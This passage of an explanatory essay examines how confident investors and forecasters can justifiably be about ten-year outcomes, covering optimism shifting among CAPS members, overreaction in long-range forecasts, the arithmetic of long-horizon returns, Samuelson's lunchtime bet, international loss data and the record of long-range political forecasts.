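The experiments also asked about the same kind of event at two dates, such as a test next week or a test in several months. A ten-year return, however, combines ten years of returns, and if good and bad years partly cancel out, some extra confidence about the total is justified. Asking investors about next year's return and then about the return in the tenth year alone would match the experiments more closely, and cancelling out could not justify being surer about the tenth year.

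Surveys also do not show that distance generally makes investors surer of a good result. The typical member of the American Life Panel put almost the same odds on a gain over ten years as over one. Finance executives did put better odds on a gain over ten years, but the historical record justifies most of the increase.

### Moving a hope to a later date

Unlike the students in these experiments, members of CAPS, a website run by the investment company The Motley Fool, predict share returns. They choose a horizon of three weeks, three months, one year, three years or five years, and say whether a share will do better or worse than the S&P 500 over that time. For *Optimism Shifting*, Cassella, Dim and Karimli (2024) collected about 5.4 million predictions that some 190,000 members made between April 2006 and December 2022. Leaving out predictions with no fixed horizon and some other cases reduced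 this to 3.1 million from about 75,000 people.

Members were more optimistic at longer horizons. They expected the share to beat the index in 64% of three-week predictions, 79% of one-year, 90% of three-year and 85% of five-year predictions. Members may choose long horizons for the shares they like best, so this does not show that the same person becomes more optimistic as the horizon lengthens.

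To see how people respond to bad news, Cassella and colleagues looked at cases where a member replaced a prediction with a new one about the same share within five days. CAPS allows each member only one active prediction per share, so changing the horizon takes a deliberate step. They defined bad news as the share doing worse than the S&P 500 over the previous week. The table uses their basic estimates to show how much bad news changed the chance that the new prediction would be optimistic.

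| Member's old prediction | New horizon the same or shorter | New horizon longer |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −6.0 points | −4.8 points |
| Pessimistic | −13.9 points | −21.0 points |
| Gap between optimists and pessimists | 7.9 points | 16.2 points |

Cassella and colleagues emphasise that optimists react less to bad news than pessimists do, and that this gap is about twice as wide among members who chose a longer horizon. They conclude that optimists treat bad news as relevant only to the short run, which they call *optimism shifting*.

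The optimists' own reactions give weaker support for this. Those who lengthened their horizon reacted to bad news only about one point less than those who did not, and in some versions of the estimate there was no difference. Most of the widening comes from former pessimists, who reacted more strongly when they lengthened their horizon. Cassella and colleagues also describe, but do not print, a separate and more direct estimate showing that optimists lengthen their horizons after bad news.

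Other tests suggest that the pattern arises partly because investors want to protect a hope. The extra gap was about 13 points for small companies' shares, which private investors tend to favour, and about 2 points for larger ones. It was no smaller among more experienced members, whereas a simple mistake might become less common with experience. The pattern was also no stronger for the shares and periods where a rebound after a fall was most likely, so a justified expectation of recovery does not seem to explain it. Cassella and colleagues found a similar, smaller effect on another investment site, Seeking Alpha, where they judged each writer's horizon by the amount of long-term language in an article.

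According to Cassella and colleagues, members who stayed optimistic and lengthened their horizon later did badly, trailing those who simply stayed optimistic by an estimated 5.4 percentage points over three months and 7.9 points over a year.

Those figures leave out a separate term in the same calculation, which adds 6.0 points to the three-month return of everyone who lengthened their horizon. With that term included, optimists who lengthened their horizon did slightly better than optimists who did not, by about half a point over three months and just under one point over a year. They did worse than members who lengthened their horizon but turned pessimistic, by 5.6 points over three months and about the same over a year, though the one-year gap could easily be due to chance. So the returns suggest that staying optimistic was a mistake for these members, but not that lengthening their horizon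 made it worse.

The study followed returns for a year at most, but many of the predictions ran for three or five years, and a share that trails the index for a year can still beat it over five. CAPS predictions are also yes-or-no, so they don't show how sure members were. Still, the study is the closest evidence on investors who respond to a bad year by saying that the share will do well in the end.

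### Mistaking recent news for a lasting change

Forecasters can also go wrong about the distant future by reading too much into the recent past. Suppose a company's profits grow by 7% a year in the long run, and half of any departure from that average carries over into the following year. After a year of 20% growth, the best forecast is 13.5% for next year and about 7% for the tenth year. A forecaster who wrongly concludes from the good year that the long-run average has risen to 9% will forecast 14.5% for next year, one point too high, and about 9% for the tenth year, two points too high.

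In general,

forecast error = (1 − ρʰ) × error in the long-run average

where ρ is the share of a departure that carries over each year and h is the horizon in years. The error grows with the horizon because the effect of recent growth fades and the forecast depends more and more on the supposed average. It is also larger when ρ is small, because the recent news then fades faster.

Afrouzi, Kwon and colleagues (2023) found both patterns in a large experiment, reported in *Overreaction in Expectations*. Participants forecast series of random numbers. The researchers had set the rules that produced each series, so they knew what a good forecast would be. Participants overreacted to the latest number, and overreacted more when departures from the average faded quickly and when the horizon was longer. Unlike the exam studies, this experiment asked people to forecast numbers they could not influence.

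Professional economists make a similar error. Halperin and Mazlish (2025), in *Overreaction and Forecast Horizon*, studied forecasts of economic growth, inflation, consumption and investment in 89 countries, some going back to 1989. The forecasts covered each year up to five years ahead and the average of years six to ten. At horizons of up to one year, economists changed their forecasts too little when news arrived. From two years onwards they changed them too much, and the overreaction for years six to ten was more than twice that for year five. At every horizon, unusually high or low forecasts tended to be too extreme.

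Halperin and Mazlish suggest that long-range forecasts may overreact because they depend on weak, noisy evidence. One quarter's growth is strong evidence about this year but very weak evidence about the year after next, and forecasters may not discount it enough for the later year. Halperin and Mazlish had only the average forecast for each country, so they could not see how individual economists behaved. Their results also concern the central forecast, and a forecaster who moves that figure too far could still give a range wide enough to contain the outcome.

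Forecast errors may depend on how a shock's effects unfold as well as on the forecast horizon. *Explaining the Macroeconomic Inertia Puzzle* (2026) attributes such errors to extrapolation, which means expecting a recent movement to continue. When a shock's effects build up slowly and then fade, as an oil shock's effects on output do, extrapolation makes forecasters react too little at first and too much later. When the effects are largest immediately, as they are on consumer prices, forecasters overreact from the start.

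Overreaction can inflate stock prices. In *Belief Overreaction and Stock Market Puzzles*, Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2024) built an index of expected earnings growth for the S&P 500 from analysts' *long-term growth forecasts*, which predict a company's yearly earnings growth over roughly the next three to five years. They found that good news makes investors too optimistic about long-term growth, so share prices rise too far and returns are low when the growth disappoints. Halperin and Mazlish found the same link between long-term expectations and weak returns in their American data, but across all their countries short-term expectations predicted returns better.

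Investors also seem to expect unusual returns to last too long. In *Excess Persistence in Return Expectations*, Gandhi, Gormsen and Lazarus (2023) studied option prices for 20 share indices, a survey of professional forecasters, and the Duke survey of finance executives. An executive's one-year and ten-year forecasts together imply an expected return for the nine years starting a year after the forecast. The researchers compared that implied return with what executives expected once the year had passed. For each additional percentage point of implied return, the later expectation fell short of it by about 0.15 points more. The corresponding figures were 0.19 points for the professional forecasters and 0.34 for option prices, both over much shorter horizons.

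These errors were largest in bad times. During the 2008 financial crisis and the 2020 Covid crash, investors expected the extra return from holding shares to stay high for years, but within a year their expectations were almost back to normal. This fits Sias and colleagues' finding that people became more hopeful about the next ten years after the market had fallen. However, Gandhi and colleagues compared investors' expectations with their later beliefs, not with the returns they eventually earned.

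High implied returns explained only about 3% of the variation in the errors of executives' ten-year forecasts, and Graham and Harvey had found that these forecasts were much steadier than the executives' one-year forecasts. Recent news may therefore distort ten-year views of a single company or an economy more than it distorts executives' ten-year views of the whole market.

### When the result comes late or not at all

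A forecast can change as the result approaches, even if the forecaster learns nothing new. In an experiment by Shepperd, Ouellette and Fernandez (1996), described in Shepperd (2005), students' first predictions of their exam scores were optimistic. Their predictions were accurate after the exam and again 30 minutes before they received their scores. Just before they got their scores, they predicted lower ones than they had earned. An investor with a ten-year horizon does not face such a moment for years, and can stay optimistic for most of that time.

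People do not always learn from results, either. Sanna and Schwarz asked another group of students, who had just learned their grades, how they would have rated their chances beforehand. Those who thought they had done well said 9.5, and those who thought they had done badly said 6.6. Students asked a month before the exam had averaged 8.2. If people misjudge their earlier views after a few weeks, an investor without a written forecast is unlikely to remember accurately how sure they felt ten years ago.

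Investors also get very few results to learn from. Someone who makes a ten-year forecast every year from the age of 25 sees the first outcome at 35. By 65, they will have seen about thirty outcomes, but these cover only four separate decades. One long boom could make most of their forecasts look good, regardless of their skill.

Some evidence suggests that feedback helps forecasters judge how sure to be. The forecasters in Moore and colleagues' tournament, who soon saw their scores, were close to calibrated on average, though their short horizons may explain part of that. A direct test would give some investors regular results on their long-range forecasts and others none, then compare how sure each group became.

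CAPS ranks members by how their shares are doing each day, whatever horizon they choose, so moving a prediction from one year to five does not postpone the score. Optimists still lengthened their horizons after bad news, which suggests that keeping score may not be enough to prevent such shifts. Investors whose forecasts are not scored can put off judgment more easily, because they can start a new ten-year forecast after each bad year and never reach the end of one.

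## How much confidence a ten-year horizon justifies

Investors have good reason to be surer of a gain over ten years than over one. How much surer depends on the average return, the size of the yearly swings and how well anyone can know the average. They also have good reason to be less sure how much money they will end up with, because a longer horizon widens the range of possible final amounts.

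### Adding up ten years of returns

The calculation is easiest with *log returns*, because they add up from year to year, whereas ordinary percentage returns compound. A log return is the natural logarithm of the ending value divided by the starting value. A share that doubles has a log return of 69%, and one that halves has a log return of −69%. A doubling followed by a halving therefore adds up to zero, and the price is back where it started.

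Suppose log returns average μ a year with volatility σ, and each year is independent of the others. Over T years, the expected total is T × μ. The variances (the squares of the standard deviations) also add up, to T × σ², so the standard deviation of the total is σ × √T. Over ten years, the expected return is ten times as large as over one, but the standard deviation is only about 3.2 times as large, so a loss is less likely.

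This assumes that the investor knows μ, but in practice they have to estimate it. If they believe the average is 5% and it is really 3%, their forecast is two points too high in every year, and the errors add up to 20 points over a decade instead of cancelling out. Parameter uncertainty with a standard deviation of τ therefore adds a term that grows with the square of the horizon:

variance of the T-year return = T × σ² + T² × τ²

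Pastor and Stambaugh (2009) derive this formula in *Are Stocks Really Less Volatile in the Long Run?* for the simplest case, in which returns are independent and their volatility is known. The second term exceeds the first at a long enough horizon, however small τ is.

This example uses an average log return of 5% a year, a volatility of 16% and an uncertainty about the average of 2%, which are plausible figures for shares after inflation. In the 1890 to 2019 data from *The Long-Horizon Returns of Stocks, Bonds, and Bills* (Anarkulova, Cederburg and O'Doherty, 2021), real returns compounded at about 4.5% a year across developed countries and 6.4% in the United States. An investor who had watched 64 independent years would have an uncertainty of 2%, because the standard error of an average is the volatility divided by the square root of the number of years.

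The one-year variance is 0.0256 + 0.0004 = 0.026, so the standard deviation is 16.1%. The ten-year variance is 0.256 + 0.04 = 0.296, so the standard deviation is 54.4%. The expected ten-year return of 50% is 0.92 standard deviations above zero, which on a bell curve means an 82% chance of a gain. The 80% range extends 1.28 standard deviations either side of the expected return.

| | One year | Ten years | Thirty years |
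|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a gain | 62% | 82% | 92% |
| 80% range for the annualised return | −16% to 26% | −2% to 12% | 0.5% to 9.5% |
| 80% range for final wealth, as a multiple of the stake | 0.86 to 1.29 | 0.82 to 3.3 | 1.15 to 17.5 |
| Chance of losing more than 20% | 4.5% | 9% | 5% |
| Chance of losing more than half | almost zero | 1.4% | 2% |

Uncertainty about the average return has only a modest effect at ten years, where it makes up 14% of the variance. If the investor knew the average exactly, the chance of a gain would be 84% instead of 82% at ten years, and 96% instead of 92% at thirty. An investor who trusted only the last 16 years of data would have a τ of 4%. Their ten-year chance of a gain would be 78%, and their final wealth would range from 0.72 to 3.8 times the stake.

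Parameter uncertainty limits confidence at very long horizons. If the average return were known, the range for the annualised return would narrow towards a single value as the horizon lengthened, and the chance of a gain would approach 100%. With a τ of 2%, the range never gets narrower than about 2.6 points either side, and the chance of a gain never exceeds 99.4%.

The assumed average return matters more at ten years. Lowering it from 5% to 3% cuts the chance of a gain from 82% to 71%, and raising it to 7% increases the chance to 90%. The American figures that Sias and colleagues used imply an average log return of about 9.6% a year before inflation. With that average, the formula gives a 96% chance of a ten-year gain, the same as the historical frequency in their data. An investor who is too optimistic about the average will therefore be too sure of a gain, even if their range is the right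 width.

### Everyday claims about the long run

The arithmetic supports an investor who says that next year is unpredictable but that the market will probably be higher in ten years. An investor who calls that gain certain is overprecise, because an 82% chance of a gain means that nearly one decade in five ends in a loss.

The arithmetic also supports the claim that the average yearly return is easier to forecast over a decade, because the 80% range narrows from 41 points wide to 14. That is still wider than the Duke executives' average range of 9.4 points.

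The range of money an investor could end up with widens over a longer horizon, even though the range of annualised returns narrows. For a $10,000 investment, the range is about $8,600 to $12,900 after one year and about $8,200 to $33,000 after ten. A small difference in annualised return compounds into a large difference in wealth, so ten years at 12% leaves about four times as much money as ten years at −2%. In *Risk over time*, Norstad blames much of the confusion on a popular type of chart, in which bars showing the best and worst annualised returns shrink as the holding period lengthens. Bars showing total returns would grow.

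A longer horizon does not make every bad outcome less likely. In the example, the chance of any loss falls from 38% to 18% over ten years, but the chance of losing more than 20% doubles. Using a similar model of the S&P 500, Norstad calculates that the chance of losing money falls from 31% over one year to 19% over three, while the chance of losing at least 20% rises from 5.0% to 6.4%. He points out that the index lost 61% from 1930 to 1932, although its worst single-year loss was 43%.

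The claim that a long-term investor has time to recover from a crash relies on the assumption that good years tend to follow bad ones. Suppose the investor in the example loses 30% in the first three years. If later returns are independent of earlier ones, the remaining seven years can't be expected to be better than usual, and the chance of being ahead at the end of the decade falls from 82% to a little under 50%.

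A forecast about one company deserves less confidence than one about the whole market, because a single share's price swings more. Suppose a share has the same average log return as the market, 5%, and the same uncertainty about that average, but a volatility of 40%. The chance of a gain rises only from 55% over one year to 65% over ten, and the 80% range for wealth after ten years runs from about a third of the original investment to more than eight times that investment.

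### Samuelson's lunchtime bet

Economists have argued for decades about whether a falling chance of loss makes shares safer. In *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963), the economist Paul Samuelson described a bet he had offered colleagues over lunch. They would call a coin toss, winning $200 if they were right and losing $100 if they were wrong. One colleague refused, saying he would feel the loss more than the gain, but offered to take 100 such bets.

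The colleague was right about the odds. He needed to win only 34 of the 100 tosses to come out ahead, and the chance of winning fewer is less than one in 2,000. Samuelson objected that the colleague had considered only the chance of a loss and not its size, which could now reach $10,000.

Samuelson proved that people who would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth they might reach during the series should also refuse the series. Before the last toss, they face a single bet they would refuse, so they should prefer 99 tosses to 100. By the same reasoning, they should prefer 98 to 99, and so on down to none. The proof assumes that people maximize expected utility, which is the average of how much they value each outcome, weighted by its probability.

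Samuelson called it a fallacy of large numbers to accept the long series of bets merely because a gain is almost certain. The mistake is in the choice, not in the calibration. An investor can put the chance of a ten-year gain at 82% without committing the fallacy, but commits it by concluding from that figure alone that shares suit everyone with a ten-year horizon.

Refusing the bet at every level of wealth is a demanding condition, and Samuelson warned against applying his theorem to people who would accept the bet once they were richer. For example, someone who values every doubling of their wealth equally would refuse his bet only if they had less than $200. *Adding Risks* (Ross, 1999) showed that accepting a long series of good bets can be consistent with expected utility. *Samuelson's Fallacy of Large Numbers With Decreasing Absolute Risk Aversion* (Whelan, 2024) examines the same question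 for people who become more willing to take a given bet as they get richer.

Samuelson thought his colleague should have asked for 100 bets of $1 against $2, which would have divided the risk instead of multiplying it. Staying fully invested for ten years is closer to taking ten full-size bets, because the whole stake is at risk every year. Keeping a tenth of one's savings in shares for ten years is closer to dividing the risk. If we ignore compounding and the interest on the remaining savings, this offers the same expected gain as putting everything into shares for one year, with about a third of the spread in outcomes.

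Samuelson and the economist Robert Merton later applied similar reasoning to portfolios. As Norstad explains, they considered investors who would put the same proportion of their wealth into shares whether they were rich or poor. If returns are independent from year to year, these investors should also choose the same proportion at every horizon. One who wants half their money in shares for one year should want half for twenty years, even though the chance of a loss is much smaller over twenty years.

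Many people appear to judge risk by the chance of a loss. *Investment Decisions and Time Horizon* reports an experiment in which business graduate students valued simple gambles played once, 5 times or 50 times. The students realised that the spread of outcomes grows with repetition, but their risk ratings had little to do with their estimates of that spread. The ratings followed their estimates of the chance of a loss, and their choices showed Samuelson's fallacy.

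### The price of insuring a portfolio

Bodie (1995), in *On the Risk of Stocks in the Long Run*, argued that if shares became safer with time, insurance against earning less than the risk-free interest rate should cost less over longer horizons. He showed that it costs more, even if good years tend to follow bad ones.

The insurance is a *put option*, which gives its owner the right to sell the shares at a fixed price on a future date. Bodie set that price at what the money would have grown to at the risk-free rate. Advisor Perspectives' *Long-Horizon Investing, Part 2* (2023) explains that this put must cost the same as a call option that pays out everything the shares earn above the risk-free rate. A call with a longer term is worth more, so the put must be too. At 16% volatility, the Black–Scholes option-pricing formula gives a cost of about 6% of the amount invested for one year, 20%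 for ten years and 34% for thirty.

The price of insurance against a shortfall does not show how likely the shortfall is. The Black–Scholes formula uses the volatility and the horizon but not the expected return, so the insurance costs the same whether shares are expected to beat the risk-free rate by five percentage points a year or not at all. Dempsey, Hudson and colleagues (1996), in *On the Risk of Stocks in the Long Run*, argued that Bodie's reasoning was circular for this kind of option-pricing model and did not refute the conventional view.

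Insuring shares against a shortfall can cost more over a longer period even though a shortfall becomes less likely. In Norstad's model, the chance that shares earn less than a bank account paying 6% drops from 42% after one year to 10% after forty. But the shortfalls that do occur can be very large, and the insurer has to cover them. Bodie's result is therefore a good reason not to call shares safe in the long run, but it is little help in estimating the probability of a ten-year gain.

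### The American record and what investors can know

The case that shares are safe in the long run rests mainly on American history. According to InvestmentNews' *Stock risk less in long run?*, American shares had not lost money over any 20-year period since 1926, and the worst period, from January 1929 to December 1948, returned 3.1% a year. The economist Jeremy Siegel, the best-known advocate of this view, studied two centuries of returns and found that the variance per year was much lower over several decades than over short periods.

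If returns in different years were independent, the variance per year would be the same at all horizons. Siegel's finding therefore suggests *mean reversion*, a tendency for good years to follow bad ones. This could happen if prices sometimes fall because investors demand higher future returns, since the lower prices then raise later returns. Mean reversion would justify more confidence about a decade than the worked example does.

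Pastor and Stambaugh confirmed the historical pattern in American returns after inflation from 1802 to 2007. Over 30 years, the variance per year was only 28% of the one-year figure. Independent returns would produce a ratio that low only about 1% of the time, but 206 years contain fewer than seven separate 30-year periods. Pastor and Stambaugh also objected that Siegel's measure describes how returns varied around an average that investors can calculate only afterwards. People investing now therefore face more uncertainty than the record shows.

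To measure that uncertainty, they estimated how an investor with all 206 years of data should see future returns, and split the variance into five parts. Ordinary yearly fluctuation contributes the same amount per year at every horizon. Mean reversion reduces the variance, and more so at longer horizons. The other three parts increase it, also by more at longer horizons. They are the investor's uncertainty about today's expected return, about how it will change, and about the estimates of the long-run average and the other numbers in the model.

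The three increases outweighed the reduction. The variance per year was about 45% higher over 30 years than over one, and about 80% higher over 50 years. Even so, Pastor and Stambaugh calculated a 76% probability that an investor who knew the model's true parameter values would find the variance per year lower over 30 years than over one. Their investor does not know those values, and so has to allow for uncertainty about the average return and for the unlikely cases in which long-run variance is very high.

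At ten years, the evidence is more mixed. Pastor and Stambaugh often, but not always, found a higher variance per year over ten years than over one. When they used only the second half of their sample, one of their two models gave a lower variance per year over horizons of up to about 18 years than over one year.

The answer also depends on how much the investor assumes. Pastor and Stambaugh estimated the expected return from dividend yields and interest rates, without assuming that these capture it fully. With that assumption and data from 1952 onwards, the variance per year over 50 years would have been 0.6 times the one-year figure, instead of 1.3 to 1.4 times. An investor who assumes that shares never have a lower expected return than safe assets is also less uncertain, and can conclude that shares are less volatile in the long run. According to *On the Long Run Volatility of Stocks*,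 an earlier study by Barberis that allowed for parameter uncertainty supported the conventional view, while a later one by Pettenuzzo and Timmermann that allowed for sudden changes in how returns behave contradicted it.

The worked example shows how much the dispute matters for a ten-year forecast. In the American record that Sias and colleagues used, the variance per year over ten years was about 55% of the one-year figure. With that much mean reversion, the chance of a gain would be 91%. If the variance per year were instead 45% above the one-year figure, as Pastor and Stambaugh found for 30 years, the chance would be 79%. Lowering the assumed average return from 7% to 3% has a larger effect, reducing the chance from 90% to 71%.

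The dispute has more effect on how much to invest. Pastor and Stambaugh calculated the best plan for a cautious investor who must decide in advance how much to hold in shares each year until retirement. With 30 years to go, the investor should start with about 85% in shares if they ignore uncertainty about the model, but 57% if they account for it. Pastor told InvestmentNews in *What if stocks are not for the long run?* that he had slightly reduced his own long-term holdings because of the study, but he remained heavily invested in shares because his salary as a tenured professor was as safe as a government bond.

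### Losses in other developed countries

American investors may have been lucky. CFA Institute's *What Price Risk* notes that researchers had not yet compiled comparable data for other countries when Siegel began his work. Later collections still drew criticism for omitting markets that collapsed, such as Russia's, or dwindled, such as Austria's after the war. A record that covers only surviving markets makes shares look safer than they were for investors who could not know which markets would survive.

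Anarkulova and colleagues tried to correct for this by including each country from the time it would have counted as developed, judged by its farm workforce or, after 1948, by its membership of an international economic organisation. They also kept the wars, hyperinflations and stock exchange closures that other datasets omit. They then joined random stretches of consecutive months, averaging about ten years, into ten million possible futures. This keeps any mean reversion within each stretch.

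| Horizon | Chance of a loss, worked example | Chance of a loss after inflation, American data | Chance of a loss after inflation, 38 developed countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 38% | 32% | 37% |
| 10 years | 18% | 13% | 22% |
| 20 years | 11% | 4% | 16% |
| 30 years | 8% | 1% | 13% |

The chance of a loss falls with time in every column, but much less outside the United States. At ten years, the worked example's chance of a loss is between those in the two sets of data. Its 80% range for final wealth, 0.82 to 3.3 times the stake, is also similar to the ranges of 0.92 to 3.7 for American data and 0.67 to 3.6 for all the countries.

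The bell curve badly understates extreme losses. In the worked example, the worst 1% of decades leave the investor with less than 47% of the stake, compared with less than 14% in the developed-country data. An investor who uses a bell curve may therefore have a reasonable 80% range and still be far too sure of avoiding a disastrous loss.

An earlier study by the same researchers, *Stocks for the Long Run?* (2021), used about 2,700 years of returns from 39 countries and put the chance of a loss after inflation over 30 years at 12.1%. Japan is the clearest recent case. It had the world's largest stock market at the end of 1989, and over the next 30 years its shares lost 21% after inflation. Based on American data alone, the probability of a result that bad was 0.5%.

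These estimates also rest on much less independent evidence than 2,700 years of data would suggest, because countries share wars and financial crises. Combining the countries assumes that an American's next decade could resemble any developed country's past. Anarkulova and colleagues defend this assumption partly by arguing that American shares probably returned more than investors had expected, because the extra return people demand for holding shares fell unexpectedly.

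Even with American data alone, LeBaron put the chance of a "lost decade" for shares at about 12%. The estimate fell only to 10.6% when he sampled blocks of consecutive returns, which allows for mean reversion. Investors can also reduce the risk of a poor result at home by holding foreign shares. In the developed-country data, a portfolio of other countries' shares had an 18% chance of a real loss over ten years, compared with 22% for domestic shares. Over 30 years, the chances were 4% and 13%.

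### Why valuation ratios seem to predict ten-year returns

Some investors base their confidence about the next decade on *valuation ratios*, which compare current share prices with measures such as companies' earnings or dividends. In past data, these ratios predict the next year's return poorly but appear to predict the next ten years' return well, since high ratios have tended to come before low returns. This looks like direct evidence that the distant future is easier to predict.

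The evidence for ten-year forecasts is much thinner than it looks, because the decades overlap. A century of returns contains 91 ten-year periods if a new one starts every year, but only ten that share no years. The decades starting in 1950 and 1951 have nine years in common, so a crash or boom in those years affects both. Starting a new decade every month produces more than a thousand periods but adds almost no information. Valuation ratios also move slowly, so a century contains only a few long swings from cheap to expensive and back.

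Suppose a researcher finds a correlation of −0.5 between a valuation ratio and the following ten-year return. If the ratio had no predictive power, ten separate decades would produce a correlation at least that strong, positive or negative, about 14% of the time. If the researcher treated the 91 overlapping decades as separate, they would put the probability at less than one in a million.

Researchers use statistical corrections for this problem. However, Boudoukh, Israel and Richardson (2018), in *Long-Horizon Predictability*, found that the evidence still looks much stronger than it is after the usual corrections, and that overlapping returns add little to what separate periods show. They conclude that there is much less evidence that long-run returns are predictable than published research implies, and they doubt forecasts based on stock market valuations.

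They also argue that researchers often misread results from several horizons at once. A strong result at ten years can seem to confirm a weak one at one year, although it may be the same weak result added up. Suppose a ratio explains 4% of the variation in next year's return and barely changes during the decade. The predictable part is then nearly the same every year, so over ten years its variance grows a hundredfold, while the variance of the unpredictable part grows only tenfold. The ratio then explains 100 × 4 out of 100 × 4 + 10 × 96, or 29% of the variation in ten-year returns.

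A yearly figure of about that size is realistic. Pastor and Stambaugh found that dividend yields and two measures based on interest rates together explained 5.6% of the variation in yearly returns over 206 years. They also estimated that these measures most likely captured only about 30% of the variation in the true expected return.

The historical frequency of gains also comes from only a few separate decades. If the true chance of a gain in a decade were 96%, ten separate decades would contain at most one loss about 94% of the time. If it were 82%, this would happen about 44% of the time. A century with at most one losing decade is therefore only about twice as likely if the true chance is 96% as if it is 82%, and an investor with other reasons to expect lower returns could sensibly stay near 82%.

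Valuations may still be worth using. In the developed-country data, people who invested when prices were high relative to dividends had a 16.2% chance of a real loss over 30 years, compared with 7.3% for those who invested when prices were low. But even a ratio that truly explained 29% of the variation in ten-year returns would reduce the spread of possible outcomes by only about a sixth. An 80% range of seven percentage points either side of the expected annualised return would narrow to about six.

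## How accurate ten-year forecasts have been

Investors can use the arithmetic of returns to work out how sure to be about the next decade, but judging the accuracy of past ten-year forecasts requires comparing recorded forecasts with what happened. Researchers have done this for a few questions in world politics, for companies' earnings and for market returns, and forecasters did far better on some than on others.

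### Why few records exist

The grantmaking foundation Open Philanthropy makes long-range forecasts about its own work, so it looked for evidence on how accurate forecasts at least ten years ahead had been, but found little that was useful. According to its *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, most arguments on the subject rest on anecdotes. People who think long-range forecasting works cite old forecasts that look prescient, while those who think it is hopeless cite famous failures. Both leave out the forecasts that don't suit their argument, so their examples don't show how often forecasters were right.

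Many old forecasts are too vague to score. One from 1964 predicted that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, but didn't specify how accurate a reliable forecast had to be. Another from the same year predicted "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. An investor's forecast that a company will dominate its industry in ten years has the same problem.

A precise forecast can also be hard to check, because matching data may no longer exist when the date arrives. A 1967 forecast predicted how many Americans would be aged 14 and over in 2000. Researchers who tried to check it found two sources that disagreed substantially, and one of them counted only people aged 15 and over.

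Few forecasters said how confident they were, so nobody can check their calibration. Most studies also lacked a baseline, such as assuming the trend would continue, so a high success rate might only mean that the questions were easy. As far as Open Philanthropy could tell, nobody connected with the best-known long-range studies ever checked how the forecasts turned out, which gave the forecasters little reason to be careful.

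The foundation then paid for a new study of several hundred old forecasts, many of them about technology. The scoring method caused problems because it treated every forecast as a prediction of when something would first happen. In 1978, for example, forecasters expected 55.2% of Canadian women aged 15 to 64 to be registered as employed in 1990. The actual figure was 58.5%, about three points higher, but the study marked the forecast wrong because the figure had already reached 55% in 1985. Open Philanthropy advises against drawing major conclusions from the results.

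Some of the clearer forecasts from that study show how much accuracy depends on the subject. A 1980 forecast put the world's population at 6.35 billion in 2000, about 4% too high. More than half of the people alive in 2000 had already been born by 1980, which made the forecast easier. A 1967 forecast put installed power in the European Economic Community at 3,700 megawatts in 1970 and 370,000 in 2000. Those figures only make sense for nuclear power, and the six countries then in the Community had about 90,000 megawatts of it in 2000. Open Philanthropy chose these examples for their clear wording, so they can't show how often such forecasts succeed.

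### Nuclear weapons and borders

The study of long-range political forecasts by Tetlock and colleagues avoids most of these problems, because its questions were precisely worded and its forecasters gave probabilities. In 1988, 13 people, including four nuclear specialists, forecast only which countries would become nuclear powers. In 1997, 34 people, including 11 nuclear specialists and nine border specialists, also forecast whether particular borders would change or regions would break away.

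The last three columns of the table show average Brier scores. The baseline is a forecaster who always predicted the actual frequency for each horizon. Nobody could have known those frequencies in advance, so the baseline is hard to beat.

| Question and horizon | Events that happened | Specialists | Other forecasters | Quoting the base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear status, 5 years | 1 of 42 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
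| Nuclear status, 10 years | 4 of 42 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Nuclear status, 25 years | 5 of 42 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Borders, 5 years | 4 of 40 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Borders, 10 years | 5 of 40 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Borders, 25 years | 9 of 40 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

Over all horizons, nuclear specialists did better than other forecasters, scoring 0.034 against 0.057. On borders, the specialists did slightly worse, at 0.097 against 0.092, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

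The specialists did better on nuclear weapons because they distinguished more clearly between countries that would go nuclear and those that would not. At ten years, they gave an average probability of 62% to the countries that did go nuclear and 4% to those that did not. The other forecasters gave 44% and 6%. On borders, the specialists gave 37% to the changes that happened within ten years, while the others gave 46%.

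Forecasters' error grew about 2.5 times faster with the horizon on borders than on nuclear weapons. Between 5 and 25 years, the error from quoting the base rate rose by about 0.08 in both fields, so that doesn't explain the difference. The forecasters' error rose by only about 0.04 on nuclear weapons, so they still knew something useful about the distant future. On borders it rose by about 0.09, and they beat the base rate by about a third at ten years but only slightly at 25.

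### Were the political forecasters overconfident?

In ten-year forecasts of border changes and new nuclear powers, the average probability was within two percentage points of the actual frequency for each subject. At 25 years, forecasts of new nuclear powers were about six points too high, and forecasts of border changes were about three points too low. These results are evidence against the idea that all long-range forecasters are overprecise.

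Such small errors are easier to achieve when events are rare and most answers are zero. Forecasts above 50% are a harder test. Forecasters answered in steps of ten points, so any forecast above 50% was at least 60%. The nuclear specialists were right in 77% of these cases, but the other forecasters were right in only 55%. The other forecasters were therefore overconfident in these cases, although they made only 83 such forecasts, many about the same few countries. On borders, both groups were right about three-quarters of the time.

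Besides the small samples and hurried answers, Tetlock and colleagues caution that they deliberately asked about things that change slowly, to give long-range forecasting a fair chance. They describe the result as "posing easy questions in a placid period of history". All the nuclear events came from India, Pakistan and North Korea. The specialists still had an advantage when the researchers rescored the forecasts as if Iran had also built a bomb before 2022.

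A single rare event can also reverse a ranking. In 1997, the same people estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. The nuclear specialists put it at 5% within ten years, and the others at 13%. No one used one, so the specialists scored better. If someone had used one in that first decade, the specialists' average Brier score on the 10- and 25-year questions would have been worse, at 0.85 against 0.73 for the others. A record without disasters is therefore weak evidence of how well forecasters judged the risk of disaster.

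When enough people were included, the average of their forecasts was more accurate than both the typical individual's forecast and the base rate, in each field and at each horizon. The gain was largest at 25 years, probably because individual errors were largely random and cancelled out.

Tetlock's earlier study of political experts, published in 2005, covers shorter periods but a wider range of questions. Open Philanthropy checked the published scores and found a smaller decline in accuracy than the fall to chance after five years that the study is often said to show. Experts' forecasts were weak even one or two years ahead, when they accounted for about 16% of the variation in outcomes, and only slightly weaker about three to five years ahead, when they accounted for about 13%. They were also poorly calibrated, with a typical gap of about 15 percentage points between stated probabilities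 and actual frequencies at both horizons.

The best forecasters may stay accurate further ahead. Open Philanthropy notes that in Tetlock's later tournaments, ordinary forecasters did little better than chance about a year before a question closed. The top performers, called superforecasters, did much better, and were about as accurate 375 days ahead as 125. But 375 days is still far short of a decade, and the organisers chose superforecasters for their past accuracy, so most investors could not expect to match them.

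### Analysts' forecasts of company growth

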